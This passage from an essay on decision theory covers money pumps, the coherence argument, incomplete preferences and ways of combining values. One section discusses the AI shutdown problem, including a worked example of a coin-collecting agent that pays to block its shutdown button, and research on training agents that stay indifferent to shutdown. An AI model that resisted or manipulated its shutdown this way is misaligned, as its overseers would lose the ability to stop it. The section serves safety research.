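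This is a money pump, a series of trades that are each acceptable to the agent but together leave it worse off than an option it could have kept. More generally, a strategy (a plan for what to choose at each point) is dominated if the agent prefers the result of another strategy it could have followed. Many writers on artificial intelligence have used such cases to argue that advanced agents will maximise expected utility:

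1. An agent that we cannot represent as maximising expected utility is liable to follow dominated strategies.
2. Sufficiently advanced agents will not follow dominated strategies.
3. So we will be able to represent sufficiently advanced agents as maximising expected utility.

This is called the coherence argument. Philosophers have used money pumps to argue for a different conclusion, that rationality requires an agent to satisfy the axioms.

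Both arguments seem strongest when an agent violates Transitivity. Someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and who will pay a dollar for each improvement, can start with A, pay for C, then for B, then for A, and end up three dollars poorer. As with the traveller who went in a circle, this assumes that the A she ends with is no different from the A she started with. Levine suggests that competition may weed out agents like this over time. Both arguments are harder to make for violations of Independence and Completeness.

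### The Allais choices

In 1953, the French economist Maurice Allais described two choices in which many people violate Independence. The table gives the chance of each prize:

| | $0 | $1 million | $5 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option 1A | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Option 1B | 1% | 89% | 10% |
| Option 2A | 89% | 11% | 0% |
| Option 2B | 90% | 0% | 10% |

Many people choose 1A over 1B, because they don't want to risk a certain million, and 2B over 2A, because 10% and 11% seem almost the same and $5 million is much more than $1 million. No utility function fits both choices. Writing u(0), u(1) and u(5) for the utilities of the prizes, the first choice requires

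u(1) > 0.01 · u(0) + 0.89 · u(1) + 0.10 · u(5), and so 0.11 · u(1) > 0.01 · u(0) + 0.10 · u(5).

The second choice requires

0.90 · u(0) + 0.10 · u(5) > 0.89 · u(0) + 0.11 · u(1), so 0.01 · u(0) + 0.10 · u(5) > 0.11 · u(1).

These contradict each other. Let X be $1 million for certain, and let Y be a gamble with a 10/11 chance of $5 million and a 1/11 chance of nothing. Option 1A gives an 11% chance of X, and option 1B an 11% chance of Y, with $1 million otherwise. Options 2A and 2B match 1A and 1B, except that they give nothing otherwise. The two choices therefore differ only in the prize given in the remaining 89% of cases, which under Independence should not affect the preference.

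A defender of expected utility can say that winning nothing is worse in 1B than in 2B, because someone who picked 1B would bitterly regret giving up a certain million. Winning nothing then counts as a different outcome in each gamble, and the contradiction disappears. Some people probably would feel this regret. But if we can always divide outcomes in this way, no choices can violate Independence, just as even the twitching robot counted as maximising utility.

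### Caring about risk

The philosopher Lara Buchak thinks that a person can reasonably make both of Allais's choices without expecting to feel regret. In *Risk and Rationality* (2013), she argues that people differ in how much they care about the chance of getting more than the worst result, as well as in how much they value each result. Her theory represents this with a risk function r, which turns the probability of doing at least as well as a certain prize into the weight that this improvement receives. If a gamble's prizes are x, y and z, from worst to best, its risk-weighted expected utility is

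REU = u(x) + r(chance of at least y) · (u(y) − u(x)) + r(chance of z) · (u(z) − u(y)).

If r(p) = p, this is just expected utility. A cautious person might have r(p) = p², which gives less weight to improvements that are not certain. Suppose she also assigns utilities of 0, 1 and 2 to $0, $1 million and $5 million:

| | Expected utility | Risk-weighted expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| Option 1A | 1 | 1 |
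| Option 1B | 0.99 + 0.10 = 1.09 | 0.99² + 0.10² = 0.9901 |
| Option 2A | 0.11 | 0.11² = 0.0121 |
| Option 2B | 0.10 + 0.10 = 0.20 | 0.10² + 0.10² = 0.02 |

An expected utility maximiser with these utilities would choose 1B and 2B, but this person chooses 1A and 2B, as many people do. Moving from 1A to 1B lowers her chance of winning at least a million from 100% to 99%, which subtracts 1 − 0.9801 = 0.0199 from the gamble's value to her. Moving from 2A to 2B lowers that chance from 11% to 10%, which subtracts 0.0121 − 0.01 = 0.0021. In each case, the chance of winning the larger prize adds 0.01, which is more than the second loss but less than the first.

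### Choosing before and after the draw

The objection to Buchak's theory is that such a person gets into trouble when she chooses in stages. Suppose she draws a ticket from an urn containing 89 white tickets and 11 black ones. If the ticket is white, she wins $1 million. If it is black, she chooses between $1 million and gamble Y.

Before the draw, planning to take the million is equivalent to 1A, and planning to gamble is equivalent to 1B, so she prefers the plan to take the million. But if she draws a black ticket, the million is worth 1 to her and the gamble is worth (10/11)² × 2, or about 1.65, so she will want to gamble.

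Suppose she foresees this. She expects to gamble if she draws a black ticket, so going ahead has a utility of only 0.9901 for her. Someone now offers to let her make a binding choice before the draw, for $1,000. If she pays, she will choose the million and end up with $999,000 whichever ticket she draws, so she pays as long as $999,000 has a utility above 0.9901. Her strategy is dominated, because she could have kept the $1,000 and taken the million after drawing a black ticket, which would have left her with $1 million in every case. The expected utility maximiser in the table would not pay, because he wants to gamble both before and after the draw.

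In effect, she has paid to decide before she knows the colour of her ticket. *Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty* (2013) counts paying to avoid information as a clear case of a dominated strategy, but it explains how someone who doesn't maximise expected utility can avoid doing so. The philosopher Edward McClennen proposed in 1990 that an agent should choose the best overall plan and stick to it, which he called resolute choice. A resolute person plans to take the million, declines to pay the $1,000, and takes the million if she draws a black ticket, so she violates Independence without losing anything.

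However, when she holds a black ticket, she has to turn down a gamble she clearly prefers, because of white tickets she can no longer draw. *Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty* identifies a fundamental problem for the proposal, which is whether people are psychologically able to do this. Even if they are, it isn't obvious why they should. A defender might compare it to keeping a promise, since the woman benefits overall from being someone who keeps to her plans. But a promise is usually made to someone else, who can complain if we break it, whereas the only person with an interest in this plan has changed her mind. I think this is a real disadvantage of violating Independence, though a person who cares a great deal about risk may find it worth accepting.

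### What the theorems establish

The philosopher Elliott Thornley argued in 2023 that none of the theorems that writers on AI had cited for the coherence argument's first premise establishes it.

The theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern and of Savage, and a similar one for Jeffrey's theory, are not about trades or losses, so they don't show what happens to an agent that violates their axioms. Dutch book arguments show that if an agent's degrees of belief violate the laws of probability, a bookmaker can sell it a set of bets that is certain to lose money overall, but these arguments restrict only the agent's beliefs. The complete class theorem shows that, under certain conditions, a policy is undominated exactly when it maximises expected utility for some probability distribution that rules out no possible circumstances. Of these results, it comes closest to showing that breaking the axioms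 leaves an agent worse off, but it assumes from the start that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive.

Even if this is mostly about labels, the label "coherence theorem" matters because a theorem follows from its axioms alone, whereas a money pump works only under assumptions about how the agent chooses over time. Resolute choice shows that we can question these assumptions. Levine still uses the label for von Neumann and Morgenstern's result in 2026, but he gives the danger of exploitation as a separate reason to expect agents to satisfy its axioms.

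The most careful defence of the first premise is Johan Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), which constructs money pumps against violations of each von Neumann–Morgenstern axiom. Gustafsson notes that his arguments for Transitivity, Independence and Continuity assume that the agent's preferences are complete. If his argument for Completeness fails, the others don't apply to an agent with incomplete preferences.

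### Remembering what you gave up

The student's preferences allowed her to end up with the original musical career but did not force her to. At the second trade, she had no preference between that career and law, so she could have kept law. Thornley proposes that an agent with gaps should never choose an option it considers worse than one it has already turned down. Under this rule, once the student has given up the improved musical career for law, she may not exchange law for the original one.

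Thornley also argues that the rule never makes an agent act against its preferences if its strict preferences are transitive, it knows which trades are coming, and it can predict its own later choices. Suppose the agent turns down X and then has to choose between Y and Z. It would have turned down X only if at least one of Y and Z was no worse than X. The rule could conflict with its preferences only by forbidding Y when it prefers Y to Z. But the rule forbids Y only if the agent prefers X to Y. By transitivity, it then prefers X to Z too, so both options are worse than X and it would not have turned X down.

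Gustafsson's argument depends on a principle he calls decision-tree separability, on which the rational choice at any point depends only on what can still happen. Suppose another student has the same preferences as ours but started out at the law firm, and someone offers each of them the original musical career in exchange for law. Thornley's rule forbids the first student to accept but permits the second. Under separability, their different pasts are irrelevant, so if the second student may accept, the first may too. Nothing in her preferences then protects her from the money pump.

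Separability is plausible as a general principle, since we usually tell people to forget what they can no longer change. But rejecting it affects the two kinds of agent differently. The woman with the black ticket has to choose against what she now prefers, whereas the student uses her past to settle a question that her preferences leave open.

Separability also can't rescue the coherence argument, because that argument predicts what advanced agents will do, and its second premise is that they will avoid dominated strategies. If they will, we should expect agents with preference gaps to remember what they gave up, whether or not rationality strictly requires it. Adam Bales's *Will AI avoid exploitation?* also concludes that the argument fails. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) draws on Thornley, Bales and others to argue that rationality does not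 require an agent to be globally coherent, as an expected utility maximiser is, and that designers could build systems whose preferences are coherent only locally.

### Looking ahead

An agent that remembers the past can still miss a better outcome. Suppose the student starts with the original musical career. Someone will offer her law in exchange and, if she accepts, will then offer her improved music in exchange for law. If she trades only when she prefers what she would get, she will refuse law and miss the improved career. To prevent this, Thornley later proposed a broader rule, the Caprice Rule. The agent should not follow a sequence of trades if another available sequence leads to a result at least as good on all of the agent's utility functions and better on at least one. It may choose arbitrarily among the remaining sequences. This rules out staying with the original musical career,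 because trading twice leads to a better one.

Sami Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) formalizes this idea. It adapts Strong Maximality, a choice rule from Bradley's *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency* (2015). The rule first eliminates every option that the agent considers worse than another. It then eliminates any remaining option if the agent is indifferent between it and an eliminated one, and repeats this step until it can eliminate no more. The second step matters only for agents whose preferences may be intransitive. Bradley shows that the rule always leaves something to choose if and only if the preferences satisfy a condition named after the economist Kotaro Suzumura. The condition is that if options form a cycle in which each is at least as good as the next, none is strictly better than the next.

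Petersen's rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality, applies this test to whole plans and adds a tie-breaker. Among the plans that pass the test now, the agent may choose any that was not worse than another such plan at an earlier point. Petersen distinguishes forcing money pumps, in which the agent's preferences compel it to accept a loss, from non-forcing ones, such as the student's, in which they only permit the loss. Agents that satisfy Suzumura's condition avoid forcing money pumps when they know which options they face, even if they never look ahead. Agents that follow Petersen's rule avoid non-forcing money pumps too.

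The result also covers uncertain events. If the agent simply reconsiders its plans at each point, the proof requires that an event's probability not depend on what the agent plans to do afterwards. The proof does not need this restriction if the agent reasons backwards from its own future choices. Strong Maximality without the tie-breaker would not be enough in that case, because the agent compares only the options at each point and can overlook a better one elsewhere in the tree.

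### A committee ordering pizza

John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, has defended both sides of this dispute. In *Why Subagents?* (2019), he compared an agent with gaps in its preferences to a committee whose members each have a utility function and can veto any trade. If one member wants pepperoni and the other wants mushrooms, the committee keeps whichever pizza it already has, and it never trades in a circle. Wentworth argued that such a committee can represent any consistent preferences over finitely many options. He also applied the model to financial markets, which generally don't have a single utility function and whose behaviour depends on how wealth is distributed among the traders.

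Four years later, in *Why Not Subagents?*, Wentworth and David Lorell argued that the committee does lose something. In their example, David and John have the following utilities for three of the toppings:

| | Mushroom | Pepperoni | Anchovy |
|---|---|---|---|
| David | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| John | 2 | 3 | 1 |

Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but they disagree about how anchovy compares with each. John will veto a trade from mushroom to anchovy, and David will veto one from anchovy to pepperoni. To see why this is costly, we can add some invented frequencies. Half the time they start with mushroom and someone offers them anchovy, and half the time they start with anchovy and someone offers them pepperoni. They have four possible plans:

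| Plan | David's average | John's average |
|---|---|---|
| Never trade | 2 | 1.5 |
| Always trade | 2.5 | 2 |
| Trade only mushroom for anchovy | 3 | 1 |
| Trade only anchovy for pepperoni | 1.5 | 2.5 |

With their vetoes, they never trade, although both would do better if they always did. They should therefore sign a contract in which each gives up one veto. They will still get anchovy half the time, but will get pepperoni instead of mushroom the other half. They will also behave as if they had a single ranking, with pepperoni first, then anchovy, then mushroom.

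If one kind of offer is more common than the other, they can randomise the contract. Suppose they start with anchovy three quarters of the time. If they always traded, David's average would fall from 2.5 to 2.25. But if John always gives up his veto and David gives up his with probability one third, they will still get anchovy three quarters of the time, and pepperoni instead of mushroom the rest of the time. Each then gains 0.25 on average.

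Wentworth and Lorell argue that this works whenever an agent prefers one option to another and has a gap between each of them and some third option, so such an agent has a reason to complete its preferences. We can give a utility function to an agent without such gaps, so they conclude that an agent with an undominated strategy is a utility maximiser. They present their argument as a sketch and list several weaknesses, including that the members ignore the future when they trade but consider it when they sign the contract.

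Thornley replied that the loss comes from this short-sightedness. In our example, "never trade" is the only plan that is worse than another for both members. A committee that compares whole plans in advance will avoid that plan without a contract, and its preferences still don't determine which of the other three to follow.

Wentworth objected that real agents rarely know which trades are coming. Thornley answers that an agent can assign probabilities to future trades and compare the resulting lotteries. If it is completely unaware of a trade, it won't notice the loss, so the loss gives it no reason to change. But evolution or a training process could still change it. Wentworth and Lorell mention this possibility, and I think it is their best argument, because it doesn't require the agent to foresee anything. It shows that training may favour complete preferences in some environments, which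 is much weaker than the original claim that an agent with incomplete preferences is bound to lose.

People also disagree about what counts as a loss when later trades are uncertain. Suppose the student has the original musical career, and switching to law would give her a 50% chance of later being offered improved music. If she switches and accepts any such offer, she will end up with either law or improved music. She considers neither worse than the original career, and she prefers improved music to it. One commenter argued that keeping the original career is therefore dominated.

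Thornley showed that this way of ranking lotteries leads to a cycle. Let A and B be options with a gap between them that remains when either is made slightly better (A+ or B+) or slightly worse (A− or B−). The commenter's principle requires the agent to prefer B to a coin toss between B− and A+, that toss to A, A to a toss between A− and B+, and that toss to B. An agent that followed the principle would therefore have the kind of preferences that the money pump against intransitivity exploits.

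### Do the gaps survive?

Another worry is that the rule removes the gaps it was supposed to preserve. After the student has exchanged improved music for law, she must refuse to exchange law for the original musical career, just as if she preferred law. As she makes more choices, the rule may determine more and more of her later ones, until she behaves like someone with complete preferences. Petersen calls this the trammelling concern.

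He first replies that we should distinguish what an agent is permitted to choose from what it chooses. Suppose a mule cannot compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water. Once it starts walking towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but this doesn't mean it preferred the hay. Similarly, an agent that selects one of several permitted plans and carries it out has not acquired a new preference.

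This doesn't cover choices that the agent did not expect. Petersen proves two further results about these, for situations without chance events. If the unexpected choices involve no new options, the agent's selection among the originally acceptable options remains arbitrary. If new options appear, the rule can make the choice less arbitrary, but only up to a limit. Suppose the options fall into classes, and the agent can compare any two options in the same class but no two from different classes. Then its choice remains arbitrary among at least as many options as there are classes. If the student's only options are the two musical careers and law, there are two classes, and she remains free to choose between law and improved music.

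This result does not apply to most ordinary gaps. The student can't compare law with the original musical career, but she preferred a musical career of (8, 11) to both. We therefore cannot sort her full range of options into separate classes.

Wentworth's main objection is that Petersen's distinction doesn't help if we care about what the agent will do. On his reading of the rule, the agent picks a plan at the start and then behaves as though it had the complete preferences that fit this plan, so the gaps disappear immediately instead of gradually. Petersen would say that the agent might equally have picked another plan, and that we couldn't have predicted which. Whether this answers the objection depends on why we wanted the agent to have gaps.

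### Agents with no preference about when they stop

Thornley wants to use preference gaps to design artificial agents that people can switch off. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, gives Thornley's formulation of the task, which is to design an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, does not try to prevent or cause the button press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently.

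Thornley proved that, under certain assumptions, an agent will reliably prevent its shutdown button from being pressed if it prefers what it expects to happen when nobody presses it, and will reliably press the button itself if it has the opposite preference. An agent with complete preferences can avoid both only by being exactly indifferent. Suppose an agent collects coins, and expects to collect 10 if it shuts down early and 30 if it doesn't. We could make it indifferent by promising it a bonus worth 20 coins for shutting down early. But if it then finds a way to collect 31 coins by staying on, it will resist shutdown, and if it finds that it can collect only 29, it will seek shutdown. A gap in the agent's preferences doesn't have this problem, because the agent can still lack a preference after either option improves slightly.

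Thornley therefore proposes that an agent should have preferences only between trajectories of the same length. For example, it would prefer collecting 30 coins in a day to collecting 29 in a day, but would have no preference between collecting 30 coins in a day and 10 in an hour.

To see how this could prevent resistance, suppose the button has a 50% chance of ending the agent's work early. By spending one coin, the agent can reduce this chance to 10%:

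| | Early shutdown | Late shutdown | Average coins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the button alone | 50% chance of 10 coins | 50% chance of 30 coins | 20 |
| Block the button | 10% chance of 9 coins | 90% chance of 29 coins | 27 |

An agent that maximises its expected number of coins will block the button. But at each trajectory length, blocking leaves the agent with one coin fewer, so an agent that prefers lotteries that do better at every length will leave the button alone. This preference is an extra condition on how the agent ranks lotteries, because the gaps alone don't determine whether it prefers one of these lotteries to the other. The preference is compatible with Lederman's Negative Dominance, since the agent prefers 10 coins to 9 when both trajectories are short.

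If the coherence argument were sound, a sufficiently advanced agent could not keep this design. We would expect it to maximise some utility function and so to care about when it shuts down, except in the rare case of exact indifference. If the argument fails, an agent's preferences about when it shuts down depend on how its designers train it.

### Training such agents

As Thorstad reports, Carissa Cullen and colleagues (2026) have trained agents along these lines in small grid worlds. An agent moves between squares and collects coins, and it can make the game last longer by moving onto a button. Their training method aims at agents that score highly on two measures. Neutrality measures how evenly the agent spreads its choices over the possible lengths l of the game:

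Neutrality = −Σ P(l) · log₂ P(l)

With two possible lengths, this is 1 if the agent chooses each half the time, and about 0.47 if it chooses one of them 90% of the time. Usefulness measures how many coins the agent collects, compared with the most it could expect to collect in a game of the same length:

Usefulness = Σ P(l) · (expected coins at length l / most expected coins at length l)

The trained agents came close to the best possible score on both. This is evidence that training can produce the intended behaviour in very simple environments, but it does not establish that a more capable agent would learn to behave the same way.

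Thorstad's main criticism is that such agents perform badly when a longer life would be useful. Suppose an agent can collect one coin in the short game and two in the long one. An ordinary agent extends the game and gets two coins, while a neutral agent extends it half the time and averages 1.5. With 100 coins in the long game, the neutral agent averages 50.5, but its usefulness score is still 1 because it does as well as it can at each length. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure differs from usefulness in the ordinary sense.

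We can't fully remove this loss without giving up the proposal. An agent that ignores a small increase in the long game's coins passes the small-improvement test for a gap. But if a large enough increase made it choose the long game, it would have a reason to resist shutdown whenever it had enough to gain. The loss may matter less when other people mainly determine how long a task lasts, as they usually do when someone else controls the switch.

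Thorstad also questions whether gaps are necessary. Thornley's theorem assumes that the agent doesn't care whether it tried to manipulate the button, as long as the results are the same. Thorstad gives the example of his dog, who prefers eating something disgusting to not eating it, but drops it when asked. An agent that cares about what people want could likewise prefer to keep working in general but to stop when asked. A request to stop is also evidence that continuing would be harmful. So an agent with complete preferences might shut down willingly if it understands the request and cares enough about human wishes. Thornley thinks it would be hard to train an agent to be reliably averse to manipulating the button. Thorstad replies that an agent could fall well short of always doing what we want and still stop when someone urgently warns it of a catastrophe.

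Benavoli and colleagues combine elements of both approaches. They model shutdown as part of a game in which a machine tries to satisfy a person's preferences, and the person's message to the machine includes whether she wants it to shut down. They require that the machine never block a shutdown she has asked for and never cause one she hasn't. They also require that its preferences about shutdown be independent of its other preferences. As their paper's title indicates, they think safety requires incomplete preferences even when the machine is trying to do what the person wants.

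Wentworth's objection to Petersen is more serious when applied to Thornley's proposal than in the abstract. If an agent arbitrarily selects a plan with a late shutdown and then defends that plan against its operators, it doesn't help them that the agent could have selected an early one. The proposal fits Petersen's theorem about classes, because trajectories of the same length are comparable and those of different lengths are not. But the theorem guarantees only that some choices between lengths remain arbitrary. Petersen accepts that this is different from guaranteeing that the agent won't spend resources to change when it shuts down, which is what people need from an agent they can switch off.

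Thornley has pointed out a further limitation, which is that an agent doesn't seem to have a reason to keep a gap in its preferences. An agent usually has a reason to keep a preference, because if the preference were reversed, the agent would later make choices that it now considers worse. But if an agent with no preference between short and long trajectories came to prefer long ones, it would choose long ones, which is no worse by its present preferences than choosing short ones. Thornley suggested training agents to value keeping their current pattern of preferences, but said that he would not want to rely on it.

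## What is lost when several values are added into one number?

The student choosing between law and music was unsure how to weight pay and fulfilment, but every utility function in her set added the two. Adding is the usual way to combine several values into one number, but it rules out some reasonable choices whatever the weights are.

### A compromise that no weights favour

Suppose a nurse has a free summer and cares about two things, doing good and getting some rest. She scores three plans on each value:

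| Plan | Good | Rest | Weighted sum, with weight w on good | Lower score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic abroad | 10 | 0 | 10w | 0 |
| Beach | 0 | 10 | 10(1 − w) | 0 |
| Part-time clinic near home | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

A list of scores such as (10, 0) is called a vector. One vector Pareto-dominates another if it is at least as high on every value and higher on at least one. For example, the part-time plan would dominate a plan that scored (3, 4). None of the nurse's three plans dominates another, so all three are on the Pareto front, the set of options that no other available option dominates.

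For any w, one of the extreme plans has a weighted sum of at least 5, while the part-time plan always gets 4. Like the student's option of managing an orchestra, the part-time plan is not the best at any weight. Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) point out in *Scalar reward is not enough* that this happens wherever the Pareto front is concave, meaning that the compromises fall short of a straight line between the extremes. The part-time plan is still a sensible choice for someone who doesn't want to neglect either value, and a rule that maximises the lower of the two scores selects it.

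This isn't yet an objection to utility functions, because the lower score is also a single number. A defender could also say that the nurse used the wrong scale. If we replace each score by its square root, the part-time plan gets 2 + 2 = 4 and each extreme gets about 3.16, so the compromise now has the highest sum with equal weights. The blind spot is a problem only when something fixes the scale of the scores. For example, if "good" is the number of patients treated, its square root is no longer a number of patients.

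### Averaging before or after combining

Now suppose the nurse can toss a fair coin to choose between the clinic abroad and the beach. If she takes the lower score for each result and then averages, the toss is worth ½ × 0 + ½ × 0 = 0, much less than the part-time plan. If she averages each value first, the toss gives (5, 5), whose lower score is 5, so it beats the part-time plan. With a weighted sum, the order makes no difference, since the toss is worth 5 either way.

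As with Mira's marbles and matchsticks, averaging first makes more sense if the nurse will face the same choice many times. But she has only one free summer, so the toss would give her one of the extremes. She considers both worse than the part-time plan, so preferring the toss would violate Lederman's Negative Dominance. It would also violate Independence. The lower of the two scores is 0 for each extreme, so she is indifferent between them, and Independence implies that a toss between them is no better than either.

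Combining the values first and then averaging, by contrast, is just expected utility with an unusual utility function. The dispute about adding values is therefore partly about whether an agent may care about the averages themselves.

Weighted sums do better if we judge plans by their averages. The toss dominates the part-time plan on average, so the part-time plan is no longer on the front, and every plan that remains there maximises some weighted sum. In general, when an agent can use lotteries, this is true of every undominated combination of averages. But the toss is optimal only under equal weights, which rate it and the two extremes as equally good, so the nurse has no reason to choose the toss over either extreme.

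Some goals require randomising. Suppose she wants to do as much good as possible while keeping her average rest at 4 or more. Her best option is to go abroad with probability 0.6 and to the beach otherwise, which gives an average of (6, 4). *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) gives the example of gathering food while keeping risk within a survival budget. No utility function can rank such a lottery above all of its prizes, because the lottery's expected utility is an average of the prizes' utilities.

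*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) shows that constrained goals can violate both Independence and Continuity. The nurse's goal violates Independence. She prefers the part-time plan to the clinic abroad because only the part-time plan meets her constraint. If we mix each of them with an equal chance of the beach, the averages become (2, 7) and (5, 5). Both mixtures meet the constraint, and she prefers the one containing the clinic abroad. This reversal is hard to defend in a single choice, but we should expect it from someone managing a budget over many choices, where rest gained in one summer makes room for work in another.

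### Putting one value first

Another way to avoid adding values is to give one of them strict priority. In a lexicographic order, named after the way dictionaries order words, the agent compares options on the first value and considers the second only if the options tie. A nurse who put good first would prefer (10, 0) to (9.99, 10).

The economist Gérard Debreu showed in 1954 that no assignment of real numbers represents this order if both scores can vary continuously. Suppose there were such a function u, with both scores running from 0 to 1. For each level x of the first value, u(x, 1) is greater than u(x, 0), so there is a gap between them. The gaps for different levels don't overlap, because every option at a higher level beats every option at a lower one. Each gap contains a fraction, so each level x would have a fraction of its own. This is impossible, because there are more real numbers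 between 0 and 1 than fractions.

With finitely many scores, we can represent the order by giving the first value a large enough weight. *EvoIdeator* (2026), which trains a language model to produce research ideas, shows how this can go wrong. It checks each idea against five primary and four secondary criteria. The reward is the number of primary criteria the idea meets if that is at least four, and otherwise the total number of criteria it meets. An idea that meets all the primary criteria therefore gets 5, while one that fails two of them but meets all the secondary criteria gets 3 + 4 = 7. Multiplying the number of primary criteria met by 5 and adding the number of secondary criteria met would always have put the primary criteria first.

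Even this repair works only when outcomes are certain. If a primary point is worth 5, a 10% chance of losing one lowers the expected total by 0.5, and gaining a secondary point is enough to make up for it. With a larger weight on primary points, a secondary point would make up for only smaller chances of losing one, but no finite weight rules out such trades.

Strict priority violates Continuity. Suppose an agent puts safety first, and prefers a safe journey with a good meal to a safe journey without one, and either to a fatal crash. Continuity requires some probability of a crash at which the agent is indifferent between the journey with the meal and a safe journey without it. No such probability exists, because the agent prefers the journey with the meal if it carries no risk of a crash, and the safe journey without the meal if there is any risk at all.

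Melvin Hausner proved in the 1950s that if we drop Continuity and keep the other three axioms, we can still represent preferences over lotteries with finitely many outcomes by giving each outcome a vector of utilities. The agent ranks lotteries by averaging each component and comparing the averages lexicographically. Such utilities are called non-Archimedean, because no amount of a lower component can outweigh any difference in a higher one. Ordinary expected utility is the case with one component.

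The vectors are less informative than they look. We can add any multiple of the first component to the second without changing any preferences, because the second matters only when the first components tie. If the components are safety and money, using "money plus five times safety" as the second component represents the agent just as well as using "money". The agent's preferences therefore don't determine how much more it values the money in one outcome than in another when the outcomes differ in safety.

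### Strict priorities in sequences of choices

Hausner's theorem concerns a single choice and doesn't specify how many components there are. Shakerinava and colleagues extend it to agents that act repeatedly. They add an axiom called Memorylessness, on which past events don't affect how the agent ranks what may happen next (except that some events end the process, so that nothing afterwards matters). The utility of an event e followed by a sequence τ then takes the form

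u(e, τ) = r(e) + Γ(e) · u(τ),

where r(e) is a vector of rewards and Γ(e) is a matrix that plays the role of a discount factor.

They also give a simple condition, the Safety First axiom, that leads to exactly two components. Under this axiom, one outcome is so bad that any lottery with any chance of it is worse than every lottery without it. If the agent otherwise satisfies Continuity, each safe outcome gets the vector (0, its ordinary utility) and the disaster gets (−1, 0). A lottery with a 0.1 chance of disaster and an expected utility of 5 otherwise gets (−0.1, 4.5). The agent first minimises the chance of disaster and then chooses the best of the equally safe options.

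In an ordinary decision problem with finitely many states, where the agent discounts later rewards, some policy is best from every starting state, and it needs neither randomness nor a memory of how the agent arrived. In their last main result, Shakerinava and colleagues prove that this is also true with lexicographic rewards, under a corresponding assumption about discounting. It can fail for constrained goals, as in the example of the nurse, who needs to randomise. They trace the difference to Independence, which lexicographic preferences satisfy and constrained ones don't. So an agent can give up Continuity and still keep much of the convenience of expected utility.

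### Tiny chances

The obvious objection is that strict priority makes the second value almost irrelevant. Consider a delivery robot with three routes:

| Route | Chance of injuring someone | Minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Main street | 1 in 1,000 | 10 |
| Back streets | 1 in 1,000,000 | 12 |
| Ring road | 1 in 2,000,000 | 60 |

If safety comes first, the robot must take the ring road. This adds 48 minutes to every trip compared with the back streets and prevents one injury in two million trips, or one for about every 180 years of extra travel. Two routes will rarely be exactly equally safe, so speed would rarely affect the robot's choice. People who cross a street to pick up a $10 bill accept a small risk for a small gain, so they don't always put safety first. Shakerinava and colleagues accept that lexicographic objectives suit only cases in which the values cannot be traded off, and that these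 may be less common in practice. They also note that a simpler scalar reward may be enough when the environment is known and fixed. For example, if the robot has only these three routes, a penalty of 100 million minutes per injury also makes it choose the ring road.

A common reply is to ignore risks below some threshold, but small risks add up. If the robot ignores any risk below 1 in 100,000 and then takes the quickest acceptable route, it will take the back streets. Over a million such trips, it has about a 63% chance of injuring someone, although every trip was acceptable. A limit on the total risk avoids this, but then what the robot may do today depends on the risks it has already taken and expects to take later.

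Alternatively, the robot could ignore differences in risk of less than one in a million. Suppose three routes have risks of 1.0, 1.6 and 2.2 in a million and take 60, 40 and 20 minutes. The robot prefers the second to the first and the third to the second, because each is quicker and the difference in risk is small enough to ignore. But it prefers the first to the third, because that difference in risk is large enough to count, so its preferences form a cycle. A threshold makes strict priority more reasonable but gives up some of the structure that Hausner's theorem preserves.

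Strict priority is most attractive when the first value is a rule rather than a quantity. Benavoli and colleagues argue that evading a shutdown instruction should be infinitely worse for a machine than obeying it, since otherwise a sufficiently valuable task could outweigh the instruction. They suggest that an operator's general instructions to a language model could have the same priority over a user's requests. This works well if the machine can determine whether an action would break the rule. If it has to minimise the probability of breaking the rule, the ring road problem returns, and the machine could spend all its time checking that it hasn't missed an instruction.

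### Multiplying instead of adding

We can also combine values by multiplying them. *Geometric Rationality* (Garrabrant, 2022) gives that name to a group of techniques that tend to maximise a geometric average, or equivalently the average of a logarithm. For two values a and b with equal weight, the geometric average is √(a · b). The nurse's part-time plan scores √16 = 4, while each extreme scores 0 because one of its values is zero. If she averages each value over the coin toss before multiplying, the toss scores √25 = 5.

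Some of these techniques fit the standard axioms. Kelly betting, for example, chooses stakes to maximise expected utility, where utility is the logarithm of wealth. But Nash bargaining, in which parties maximise the product of their expected gains, can rank a lottery above each of its prizes, so it violates Independence for the same reason as the rule about the lower score. *unpacking geometric rationality* calls such lotteries, or mixed strategies, crucial to the approach's benefits.

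Multiplying has the advantage that we don't need a common unit. If the nurse doubled all her scores for rest, every plan's geometric average would rise by the same factor and the plans would stay in the same order, whereas a sum would give rest more weight. But the choice of zero now matters. If she adds 10 to every score, the geometric average is √200, or about 14.1, for the extreme plans and 14 for the part-time plan, so the compromise ranks below them. In bargaining between people, zero is what each would get without an agreement. It is much less clear what zero should be for two values within one person.

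In an example it credits to Garrabrant, *solving for the optimal work life balance* treats a person as two parts, one altruistic and one that wants to relax, which bargain across the circumstances she might have been in. Under the bargain, she spends most of her time improving the world if she turns out to be well placed to do so, and otherwise she mostly plays video games.

Suppose there is an even chance that clinics will urgently need the nurse. A full summer of work is worth 10 units of good if they do and 2 if they don't, and a full summer off is always worth 10 units of rest. If she waits to find out and then maximises the product of good and rest, she will work half the summer in either case, averaging 3 for good and 5 for rest. If she plans in advance, the best plan is to work all summer if clinics need her and rest all summer if they don't. This averages 5 for each, which dominates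 the result of waiting.

But once she learns that the clinics need her, the plan gives her no rest, so the product of good and rest is now zero. Dividing her time would look better, so she has to stick to a plan she no longer favours, like McClennen's resolute chooser. A defender of sums can add that a weight of 0.6 on good leads to the same plan without requiring resolve. Working is then worth 6 in the busy summer and 1.2 in the quiet one, while resting is worth 4 in both. A critic can reply that this depends on choosing the right weight. With a weight of 0.4 she would never work, and with 0.9 she would never rest, whereas she can never abandon either value if she multiplies them.

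### Is a single reward enough?

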